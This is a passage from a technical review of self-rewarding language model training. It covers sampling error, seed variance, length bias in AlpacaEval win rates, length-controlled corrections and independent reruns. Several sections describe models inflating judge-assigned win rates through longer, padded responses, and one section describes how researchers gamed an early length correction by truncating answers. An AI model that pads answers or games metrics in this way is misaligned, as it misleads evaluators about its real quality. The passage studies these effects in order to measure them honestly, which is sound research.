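$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.204 \times 0.796}{805}} \approx 0.014$$

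or 1.4 percentage points for the final Llama 2 model. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 17.7% to 23.2%. The true standard error is probably a little smaller, because the judge in AlpacaEval 2.0 returns a probability between 0 and 1, and such values vary no more than plain wins and losses with the same average.

A gain is the difference between two uncertain scores, so its margin of error is larger than either score's. The margins below assume that the two scores are independent. They combine the published intervals for Arena-Hard and use the formula above for AlpacaEval.

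| Gain | Points | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, round 1, AlpacaEval raw | 5.4 | ±3.2 |
| Llama 2, round 2, AlpacaEval raw | 5.1 | ±3.7 |
| Llama 2, both rounds, AlpacaEval raw | 10.5 | ±3.5 |
| Llama 3, all four rounds, AlpacaEval raw | 10.3 | ±4.5 |
| Llama 3, round 4 alone, AlpacaEval raw | 0.8 | ±4.7 |
| Llama 3, all four rounds, Arena-Hard | 3.1 | ±2.8 |
| Llama 3, round 4 alone, Arena-Hard | −0.9 | ±2.9 |

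Chance variation in the prompts cannot plausibly explain either ten-point gain on AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard gain over the start model is much less certain, because its margin only just excludes zero and the intervals of the two scores overlap. The changes in round 4 are too small to show whether the model was still improving, had stopped improving or had begun to get worse.

The independence assumption probably makes these margins too wide. All the models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others. If the results of the start model and the final Llama 2 model on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the 10.5-point gain would shrink from 3.5 to about 2.5 points. Anyone with the individual verdicts can avoid the assumption by taking the difference between the two models on each prompt and calculating the standard error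 of those differences.

The same calculation weakens some comparisons with other models. In the abstract, Yuan and colleagues name Claude 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 0613 among the systems their model outperformed. The lead over GPT-4 0613 was 4.7 points, more than its margin of about 3.8, but the leads over Claude 2 (3.3 points) and Gemini Pro (3.6) were within their margins.

The evidence from parts of the benchmark is even weaker. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the complexity of each AlpacaEval prompt from 1 to 10, and found especially large gains at levels 5, 6 and 7, which contain 68, 79 and 41 prompts. A win rate near 20% on so few prompts has a margin of error of 9 to 12 points, so the apparent advantage could easily be chance.

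The judge also adds noise. In AlpacaEval's tests, the GPT-4 judge from the first version of the benchmark gave a verdict other than its most common one about 15% of the time. If such errors are independent across prompts, the variation between prompts already includes them, and they need no separate adjustment. A consistent preference for a certain kind of response, however, does not average out with more prompts.

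Researchers disagree about which benchmark has the noisier judge. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) reports that one model often received different scores on the same MT-Bench item, and recommends relying more on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. *SGDPO* (2025) reports that when GPT repeatedly judged identical responses, AlpacaEval 2.0 scores varied notably more than MT-Bench scores. Both can be right, since the score on one MT-Bench item may change a good deal while the average over all 80 questions hardly moves. The different units may also explain part of the contrast, since MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses percentages.

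The evaluation set-up can also affect the score. The 22.92% for the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the published leaderboard figure. The *Meta-Rewarding* team measured 24.57% for the same model and suspects that a different prompt template caused the difference. Comparing the old model's leaderboard figure with the new model's in-house figure would wrongly count these 1.65 points as a gain from training.

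### Differences between training runs

An interval based on prompts describes one finished model. It doesn't show how the results would differ if someone retrained the model from the same start with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the order of the training examples. Neither paper reports repeating its whole training loop.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary preference training. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Mistral-7B-Instruct three times with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, changing only the seed. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were 30.44%, 30.88% and 33.01%, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The standard deviation of the raw win rate was 1.40 points, about the same as the sampling error for a win rate near 20%. Their own method varied less, with standard deviations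 of 0.72 and 0.48 points.

Results on other tasks range from almost no variation to a good deal:

- In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), three seeds gave standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 points for ordinary DPO and for a modified version.
- In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two SimPO runs both scored 57.2%. Two runs with another preference method, KTO, scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions. The two runs with each method had the same start model, training data and test questions.
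- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice the usual sampling error. That study was about fine-tuning, not self-rewarding training.

If scores from repeated runs of round 2 with Llama 2 had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in the SimPO runs, the margin of error on the round 2 gain would grow from 3.7 to about 4.6 points. The 5.1-point gain would be only just outside that margin. The total gain of 10.5 points would still be well outside the margin of error.

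The SimPO standard deviation of 1.4 points is a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs. If the scores are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 8.6 points. The SimPO runs also trained on the same fixed pairs, whereas a self-rewarding loop samples new responses and scores in every round. An unlucky first round changes the data for the second, so the loop's results may vary more. Repeating the whole loop two or three times would measure this variation directly, though each repeat would take as much compute as the original experiment.

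### Choosing the best round

A loop produces several models, and reporting the one with the highest test score favours models that scored well partly by luck. If four rounds were equally good and their scores had independent errors of 1.4 points, the highest score would be about 1.4 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when all the models answer the same prompts, because their errors then tend to be correlated.

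In the Mistral experiment, Cho and colleagues' main results report 35.70%, from the seed they used while developing their method. Three new seeds all gave lower figures (33.89%, 34.34% and 35.30%), with an average of 34.51%. The method still beat SimPO on every seed, but the reported figure was 1.2 points above what a new user should expect.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, reports that fine-tuning results varied noticeably with the seed and that the researchers used the best single run for each model size. Developers have good reason to keep the best run when they plan to release the model, but the average over seeds is a better estimate of how the recipe will perform next time.

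Small gains are the most affected by the choice to report the best iteration. In a self-rewarding loop that Wang and colleagues ran on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-controlled win rate rose from 2.99% to 3.93% at the first iteration listed, a gain of 0.9 points, then fell to 2.74% at the next, below its starting point. With 805 prompts, the standard error of such a difference is also about 0.9 points, so there may have been no real change in either direction. Wang and colleagues kept the best iteration of each method when they compared prompt categories.

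Both original papers reported their weaker rounds. Yuan and colleagues used separate validation prompts to decide when to stop training within a round, which avoids choosing on the test itself. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* lists all four rounds but gives no rule for choosing among the ten saved versions in each. It also compares four variants of round 4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark used for the headline result. Their length-controlled win rates ranged from 32.90% to 35.83%. The main results use the variant with 35.49%, not the highest-scoring one, but a choice made after seeing test results can still favour a variant that scored well by chance.

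The best round can also differ between benchmarks. In the Llama 3 loop, round 4 scored best on AlpacaEval and round 3 on Arena-Hard. Quoting the best score from each benchmark would present two models' results as one model's and raise the reported Arena-Hard gain over the starting model from 3.1 to 4.0 points.

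## Correcting a win rate for response length

The raw win rate that Yuan and colleagues reported on AlpacaEval 2.0 doubled over two rounds, while the model's responses to the benchmark prompts more than doubled in length.

| Model | Average response length, characters | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start model | 1,092 | 9.94% |
| After round 1 | 1,552 | 15.38% |
| After round 2 | 2,552 | 20.44% |

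Yuan and colleagues noted that length may be a factor in these results. Responses from the opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, average 2,049 characters. The start model's responses were about half that long, and the final model's were about a quarter longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. If the evaluation judge gives any credit for length alone, this put the start model at a disadvantage and gave the final model an advantage.

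Longer responses can also be better. A model that averages 1,092 characters may well leave out things that users want to know. But a raw win rate counts a win from covering more information the same as a win from padding.

GPT-4 grouped the paper's prompts by how long a response each one called for. The win rate rose across the groups, so the gain was not confined to requests for long texts. But the model could still have written more than it needed to in every group, so this breakdown does not rule out an effect of response length.

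### How a small preference for length compounds

Suppose the lengths of responses to a prompt have a standard deviation of 400 characters, and the training judge's scores correlate with length at only 0.2. If scores and lengths follow a normal distribution, the highest-scored of four responses will be about 165 characters longer than the lowest-scored one on average. With seven responses, the gap is about 215 characters. Picking the highest- and lowest-scored responses helps a weak judge rank the pair correctly by quality, but it also widens the difference in length.

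DPO then trains the model on thousands of such pairs. Extra length is an easy pattern to learn because it looks much the same across prompts, whereas what makes a response accurate or well organised varies. The DPO loss also sets no limit at 165 characters, since it keeps falling as the model separates the two responses further.

The next round starts from the more verbose model. Its responses vary around a higher average length, and the judge again gives slightly higher scores to the longer ones. Length can therefore keep growing even if the judge's bias stays the same. In the Llama 2 loop, length grew by 42% in round 1 and 64% in round 2. This fits the explanation, but two rounds are too few to establish a pattern.

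The choice of saved version may have added to the growth in response length. Yuan and colleagues decided when to stop training by having Claude 2 compare successive versions. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, an earlier Claude model strongly preferred padded answers. If Claude 2 shared this preference, its comparisons would have favoured continuing to train for as long as the responses were getting longer.

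### The length-controlled win rate

In April 2024, three months after the self-rewarding paper, Dubois and colleagues published the length-controlled win rate, the estimate for responses of equal length. To calculate it, they fit a logistic regression to the evaluation judge's verdicts:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

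Here $q$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response $z_m$ to the opponent's response $z_b$, and the logistic function is the $\sigma$ in the DPO loss.

- **Model.** $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general strength of the tested model relative to the opponent.
- **Length.** $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each further stretch of text matters less than the one before. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.
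- **Instruction.** $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$ for the opponent, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects the comparison. This term accounts for variation between prompts and makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues estimated the prompt difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so that a new entry does not change the older scores. They then drop the length term and average the predictions:

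$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x \text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

The result still behaves like a win rate. For example, swapping the model and the opponent turns a score of 30% into 70%.

In an invented example, one prompt has a model term of −0.8, an instruction term of −0.2 and a length coefficient of 0.6. The opponent's response has 2,000 characters, and $s$ is 600.

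| Length of tested response | Length term | Predicted preference | Without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | −0.46 | 19% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 0 | 27% | 27% |
| 2,600 | +0.46 | 37% | 27% |
| 3,200 | +0.58 | 40% | 27% |

The first 600 characters beyond the opponent's length add ten percentage points to the predicted win rate, and the next 600 add only three. The length-controlled win rate is the same in every row. If training only made responses longer, the raw win rate would rise but the length-controlled one would not change.

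### What prompting alone can do to a win rate

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran the same models, without further training, with different instructions about length. One instruction asked for as much detail as possible, and another asked for the most concise response that still contained the necessary information.

| Model | Win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
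| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 0613 | Raw | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 0613 | Length-controlled | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Length-controlled | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

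GPT-4 0613's raw win rate was 13.8 points higher with the detailed instruction than with the concise one, a larger difference than the 10.5 points Llama 2 gained from two rounds of training. GPT-4 Turbo's responses when prompted for detail beat its ordinary responses 64.3% of the time.

Length control removed nearly all of the change in win rate caused by varying the instruction for Mixtral, but much less of it for GPT-4 0613 and Claude 2.1. Switching from the standard to the detailed instruction still raised GPT-4 0613's length-controlled win rate by 3.6 points and Claude 2.1's by 5.0. Some of that increase may reflect better responses, because a detailed response can contain facts that a shorter one leaves out. Still, a length-controlled gain of three or four points is weak evidence that responses improved if they also became much longer.

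Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered only 38 models, and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the corrected ranking is probably, but not certainly, closer to human preferences.

### Limits of the correction

The regression in the published metric has a term for length but none for the judge's other biases, such as favouring formatting or a confident tone. Dubois and colleagues point out that such terms could be added. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that its automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy, which correcting for length would not fix because responses of any length can contain factual errors.

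The corrected win rate is also computed from the same judge's verdicts, so its size depends on the judge. GPT-4 0613 has a length-controlled win rate of 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. The size of a gain probably depends on the judge too, although the five models tested ranked in the same order under all three judges.

A harder problem is that length and content are difficult to separate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides a win rate into desirability, which covers length-independent qualities such as correctness and consistency, and the amount of information in the response, which depends on length. On this account, part of what looks like length bias is credit for giving more information. Setting the length term to zero can remove that credit along with the credit for padding, which would lower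 the score of a model that learned to give fuller answers. Whether that is a fault depends on what the reader wants the score to measure. Dubois and colleagues list the assumption that one wants an equal-length comparison as a limitation.

Dubois and colleagues found that they could game an early version of the correction by cutting most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the opponent's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length, giving a corrected rate of 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small unless there is clear evidence for a larger one, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

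This penalty probably also weakens the correction when a model writes more than its opponent by a similar margin on almost every prompt. The regression then has little variation for separating a constant length advantage from general strength, so some of the advantage is likely to end up in the model term, where the correction does not remove it. That may be one reason the detailed instruction still helped some models.

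### The missing figure for Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues reported only raw win rates, and nobody appears to have published a length-controlled figure for their 70B models since. Their head-to-head tests and MT-Bench scores, also judged by GPT-4, do not correct for length either.

The AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024 lists models with similar response lengths, which allows a rough guess. The last column here gives the factor by which length control changed their odds of winning.

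| Leaderboard model | Average length | Raw | Length-controlled | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 0613 | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | 2.3 |
| Guanaco 7B | 1,364 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.0 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | 0.85 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | 0.80 |

If length control affected the final Llama 2 model as it affected the two models in the table that write long responses, its win rate would fall from 20.4% to 17% or 18%. The starting model's corrected win rate is much harder to estimate. With the factors for Claude 2 and GPT-4 0613, it would rise from 9.9% to between 17% and 20%, and the gain would disappear or become a small loss. With the factor for Guanaco 7B, it would stay at 9.9%, and about eight of the 10.5 points gained would remain.

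The regression fits a separate length coefficient for each model, so a factor from another model cannot replace the actual calculation. The exercise does show that the published numbers are compatible with almost any length-controlled gain. The best-known gain from self-rewarding training is a raw gain from a model whose responses more than doubled in length, so it is not comparable to the length-controlled gains in later papers. Little or none of it may remain after length control, since an independent rerun of the loop with a Mistral model raised only the raw win rate.

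Anyone who still has the models' 805 responses and the judge's verdicts could settle the question by running the regression on them, without retraining the models.

### Choosing pairs with length in mind

A developer can also stop responses from growing longer by changing how preference pairs are chosen. The original rule pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes a "length explosion" under this rule to the judge's bias, and instead chooses the pair from two bands of scores.

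Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, and let $\rho$ set the width of two score bands. The top band runs from $S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$ to $S_{\max}$, and the bottom band runs from $S_{\min}$ to $S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$. The rule treats responses within a band as about equally good. It takes the shortest response in the top band as the chosen one and the longest in the bottom band as the rejected one.

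Here is an invented prompt with four responses and $\rho = 0.3$. The scores span 1.33 points, so each band is 0.40 wide.

| Response | Average score | Length | Band | Original rule | Band rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.33 | 2,600 | Top (3.93 to 4.33) | Chosen | None |
| C | 4.00 | 1,700 | Top | None | Chosen |
| B | 3.33 | 2,100 | Bottom (3.00 to 3.40) | None | Rejected |
| D | 3.00 | 1,400 | Bottom | Rejected | None |

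The chosen response is 1,200 characters longer than the rejected one under the original rule and 400 characters shorter under the band rule. With $\rho = 0.1$, the bands would be 0.13 wide and each would contain a single response, so the rule would pick A and D as before.

This reduces the difference in score, from 1.33 to 0.67 in this example. A large $\rho$ therefore gives shorter responses but noisier labels.

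In the self-rewarding loop with Llama 3, the researchers trained four versions of the round 4 model from the same round 3 model, changing only how they controlled response length.

| Version | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 3 | 1,967 | 34.59% | 34.87% |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0$ (original rule) | 2,063 | 36.11% | 34.68% |
| Round 4, $\rho = 0.1$ | 2,005 | 35.37% | 35.49% |
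| Round 4, $\rho = 0.3$ | 1,806 | 31.95% | 35.83% |
| Round 4, simple filter at a length of 2,500 | 1,982 | 33.33% | 32.90% |

Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 shortened the responses by about an eighth. The raw win rate dropped by 4.2 points, while the length-controlled rate rose by 1.2. A developer would have turned length control off if they looked only at the raw rate, but increased it if they looked only at the length-controlled rate.

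The rise of 1.2 points is well within sampling error, so the experiment doesn't show that the wider bands made the model better. Even the drop in the raw win rate is borderline, since the margin of error is about 4.6 points if the two scores are independent. The safer reading is that the three values of $\rho$ produced models of similar quality but different response lengths, and that the raw win rate varied with length.

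The simple length filter did worse on both win rates than the band rule with $\rho = 0.1$, and it left the responses nearly as long.

Over four rounds with the rule in place, average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters. The raw gain over the start model was 10.3 points, and the length-controlled gain was 10.0. This is the best evidence so far that a self-rewarding loop can raise a win rate by about ten points with almost no increase in response length. It comes from a different model and a modified recipe, so it doesn't confirm the original Llama 2 gain.

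The right value of $\rho$ also depends on the training. The researchers' own method, which also trains the judge, needed $\rho = 0.4$ in round 4 to hold the average response at 2,003 characters. The average was 2,127 characters at $\rho = 0.3$ and 2,212 with no length control. Anyone using the rule has to check response length in each round and adjust $\rho$.

### Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss

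Another option is to leave the pairs alone and change the loss. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, added the difference in length to the DPO margin. In the notation used for DPO above, with $|y|$ for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, their loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

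They set $\alpha$ to 0.02, so the added term is +1 when the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one. The loss then starts fairly low, and the pair's weight in the first update is $1 - \sigma(1) = 0.27$, instead of 0.5 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the term is −1 and the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the chosen response is shorter.

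Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model over three rounds, using an external reward model, Starling-RM-34B, to label the preference pairs instead of having the model score its own responses. They applied the length penalty only from the second round, because after the first round the responses were still about as long as those of the leading models.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
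|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Iterative DPO | About 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |
| Iterative DPO with length penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |

When the model was trained without the penalty, its responses grew to about four times their original length and contained meaningless repetition. It still had a higher raw win rate than the model trained with the penalty, and only the length-controlled rate ranked it lower.

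The comparison also shows that self-scoring is only partly to blame for the growth in length. A separately trained reward model that favors longer responses leads to the same growth, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports a suspected length bias in the same reward model after trying it in place of the training judge. On Arena-Hard, the length penalty raised the score from 18.1% to 20.7%, but a single pass of ordinary DPO had reached 22.1%, so controlling length did not make the extra rounds worthwhile on every benchmark.

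The band rule and the penalty both count characters or tokens, so they treat a needed paragraph the same as a superfluous one of the same length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that length and verbosity differ, and suggest training a reward model to detect verbosity directly.

### When the two gains disagree

A difference between raw and length-controlled gains can be hard to interpret, as in *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The study trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on its own judgements. The model writes four responses to a prompt and compares every pair several times, in both orders. Each response is rewarded by the share of comparisons it wins, and the model also earns a reward for verdicts that agree with the overall ranking. These rewards update the model directly, without DPO or preference pairs, so the method is related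 to the self-rewarding loop but is not a replication of it.

Ou and colleagues built length control into the reward. A comparison counts only if the winner's length is within 20% of the loser's, and a shorter winner gets a larger reward. A response of 1,000 characters that beats one of 1,100 gets 1.1 points, while a response of 1,300 that beats one of 1,000 gets nothing. In a summarization task, average length stayed at about 600 tokens with this control but passed 1,000 within a few iterations when they removed it. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's own preferences can drive growth in response length.

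On AlpacaEval 2.0, the raw win rate rose 14.8 points, from 55.07% to 69.88%, while the length-controlled win rate rose 7.5 points, from 52.37% to 59.90%. The average response became slightly shorter, going from 3,100 characters to 3,017. So although the length-controlled gain is about half the raw gain (a ratio of 0.51), this doesn't mean that half of the improvement came from longer responses.

Length control lowered the win rate by 2.7 points before training and by 10.0 points after it, even though the responses were about one and a half times as long as the opponent's both times. In the regression, the verdicts on the trained model must therefore have been more strongly related to length from one prompt to the next. The judge may have rewarded long responses more when this model wrote them. Or training may have led the model to write most on the prompts it answers best, in which case the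 regression would attribute to length some wins that were due to quality. Average lengths and win rates are not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

The same division for other training runs gives a wide range of results.

| Training | Change in average length | Raw gain, points | Length-controlled gain, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 self-rewarding loop with band rule | +3% | 10.3 | 10.0 | 0.98 |
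| Iterative DPO with external reward model | About +300% | 45.2 | 27.8 | 0.62 |
| The same with length penalty | +49% | 37.9 | 32.8 | 0.87 |
| Self-judged reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B | −3% | 14.8 | 7.5 | 0.51 |
| Meta-rewarding method on Qwen3-8B | −1% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The model with the lowest ratio is one whose responses became shorter, while the run in which responses quadrupled in length has a higher ratio. The last row comes from a comparison that Ou and colleagues ran without judge-training data. Its ratio would mean that 270% of the gain remained after the correction. In the same comparison, the ordinary self-rewarding method lowered both win rates by a little over a point, which would give a ratio of about 0.8 even though the model had not improved.

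Sampling error makes the ratio even less reliable. The raw gain of 14.8 points has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, and the length-controlled gain has sampling error too. When the raw gain is small, a one-point change in either gain can change the ratio greatly. The two win rates also usually start from different levels, so their gains in points are not directly comparable.

The ratio is therefore useful mainly for deciding when to investigate further. A low value alongside much longer responses, as in the iterative DPO run, is a good reason to suspect padding. If the length has barely changed, the next step is to compare individual verdicts on prompts where the model wrote more than its opponent with verdicts on prompts where it wrote less.

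## What independent reruns found

Other research groups have rerun the self-rewarding loop on newer and mostly smaller models, with conflicting results. Wang and colleagues trained five start models, four of which gained between 10 and 16 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zhou and colleagues trained two start models, as did Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. None of those four models ever gained as much as 4 points over its starting win rate. All three groups used some version of Mistral AI's 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral 7B, so differences in base model cannot fully explain the conflicting results.

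### Who has rerun the loop

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* repeats the loop on Llama 3 for four rounds, and four of its eight authors also worked on the original paper by Yuan and colleagues. Its result shows that the recipe works on a second model when people who know it well run it. An outside group might not get the same gain, because it wouldn't know the small decisions that a paper leaves out.

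Most outside reruns are baselines, published by researchers comparing the ordinary loop with their own competing method. These researchers have little reason to exaggerate the loop's gain, but they may stop tuning it early because a weak baseline makes their own method look better. A large gain in such a baseline is therefore good evidence that the loop can work, but a small gain is harder to interpret because the loop may have been either weak or poorly tuned.

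Community developers have no competing method to promote, but they often publish code without comparable measurements. In his notes on the original paper, Schoeninger asked whether the method would work with 7-billion-parameter models and said members of the Oxen.ai community were building an implementation. Oxen.ai's guide *How to train Mistral 7B as a "Self-Rewarding Language Model"* describes an attempt to replicate the paper with open-source components, starting from Mistral-7B-v0.1. SourcePulse's *self-rewarding-lm-pytorch* describes another implementation, a training framework by the developer lucidrains.

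Testing the reported gain requires benchmark scores from before and after training, not just working code. The three research groups cite no such scores from either project. Hugging Face's *Model Card for Oasis* lists results for a Mistral 7B model that a developer trained with techniques from the paper. The result files published with that model cover tests with fixed correct answers, such as GSM8K and MMLU, and those scores are not comparable to a win rate.

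Zhou and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that they had built all their baselines themselves because open-source code and data were lacking. An official release may still have existed, but their rerun followed the published description, not Meta's own scripts. All three groups trained new models and none re-evaluated the original 70B models, so their reruns test the recipe as an outside reader would reconstruct it. Two of the groups made new data for teaching the model to judge, while Chen and colleagues left that step out.

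### The results side by side

The gains below are in percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, measured from each start model. The first row is the originators' own repeat.

| Study | Start model | Evaluation judge | Rounds | Raw gain, last round | Length-controlled gain, last round | Best length-controlled gain (round) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct with judge training | GPT-4 Turbo | 4 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 (4) | +3% |
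| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | 4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 15.6 (4) | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 4 | 13.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 (4) | +42% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 4 | 19.1 | 12.8 | 13.4 (3) | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o | 4 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 10.2 (2) | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4o | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 (1) | Not reported |
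| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 12.3 | 0.5 | 3.2 (1) | +85% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 (1) | +24% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-DPO | GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 4.3 | −1.3 | 3.6 (2) | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 (1) | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues present their summary figures as the best iteration of each method, but every figure for the ordinary loop comes from the last round, even where an earlier round had a higher length-controlled win rate. Their headline gains are therefore not inflated by picking the round that happened to score highest.

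The raw win rate rose in all ten runs. The length-controlled rate rose by 10 points or more in five, and in the other five it ended within about 1.5 points of where it began. In a run outside these ten, the ordinary loop that Ou and colleagues ran on Qwen3-8B slightly lowered both win rates.

### A rerun that gained mostly length

When Zhou and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which Mistral AI had already tuned to follow instructions, the raw win rate and response length both rose steeply, much as they had in the original Llama 2 results.

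| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start model | 16.14% | 23.52% | 1,549 |
| After round 1 | 26.09% | 26.74% | 1,916 |
| After round 2 | 27.20% | 24.82% | 2,446 |
| After round 3 | 28.44% | 24.01% | 2,871 |

Most of the gain in the raw rate came in round 1, the only round in which the length-controlled rate rose. Over the next two rounds, the average response grew by another 955 characters and the raw rate rose by 2.4 points, but the length-controlled rate fell by 2.7 points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that length bias may have made the loop appear to improve the model when it had not.

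The total change of 0.5 points has a sampling margin of about 4 points either way, if the standard error of a length-controlled rate is about the same as that of a raw rate. The true gain could have been 3 or 4 points, but a gain of 10 points is very unlikely. Zhou and colleagues also trained a second version of Mistral-7B-Instruct on judge-training data in a different format, for use with their own method. Before any DPO, its length-controlled rate was 1.5 points lower than the first version's and its raw rate 1.5 points higher, so differences of that size between rounds are weak evidence of a real effect.

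The same team also started from a weaker model, the pretrained Mistral-7B-v0.3 fine-tuned on about 6,000 example responses and 2,000 judging examples. Three rounds of training raised its length-controlled win rate only from 10.65% to 10.74% and its raw win rate from 6.35% to 7.22%. Its responses grew from 965 to 1,192 characters, still little more than half the length of GPT-4 Turbo's.

Inaccurate training judges may explain these findings. Zhou and colleagues tested the judges on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better, excluding pairs that a judge scored equally. The fine-tuned Mistral judge chose the better response about 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the Mistral-7B-Instruct judge about 60% of the time. A model cannot learn much about quality from DPO if half of the preference labels are reversed.

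### Large gains at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues' Llama 3.1 70B run is the closest counterpart to the original experiment because its model is the same size as the original Llama 2 model. Over two rounds, its raw win rate rose from 12.80% to 28.20%, a gain of 15.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original. The odds of winning rose by a factor of 2.7, compared with 2.3 in the original.

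This run also has the length-controlled figures that are missing for Llama 2. The length-controlled rate rose from 19.96% to 33.51% in two rounds and reached 35.57% after four, which shows that a group outside Meta can obtain a large gain on this measure at that size. Because the model, the data and the evaluation judge were all different, the figures do not show how length control would have changed the original result.

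With Llama 3.1 8B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 8.73% to 19.92%. The average response grew from 1,324 to 1,882 characters, which is shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's average. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, prompting for more detail raised length-controlled win rates by at most 5 points, so length effects that the correction missed probably don't explain the whole 11-point gain.

The gains extend to Arena-Hard, although their size varies a great deal:

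| Start model of Wang and colleagues | Arena-Hard before | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 2.3 |

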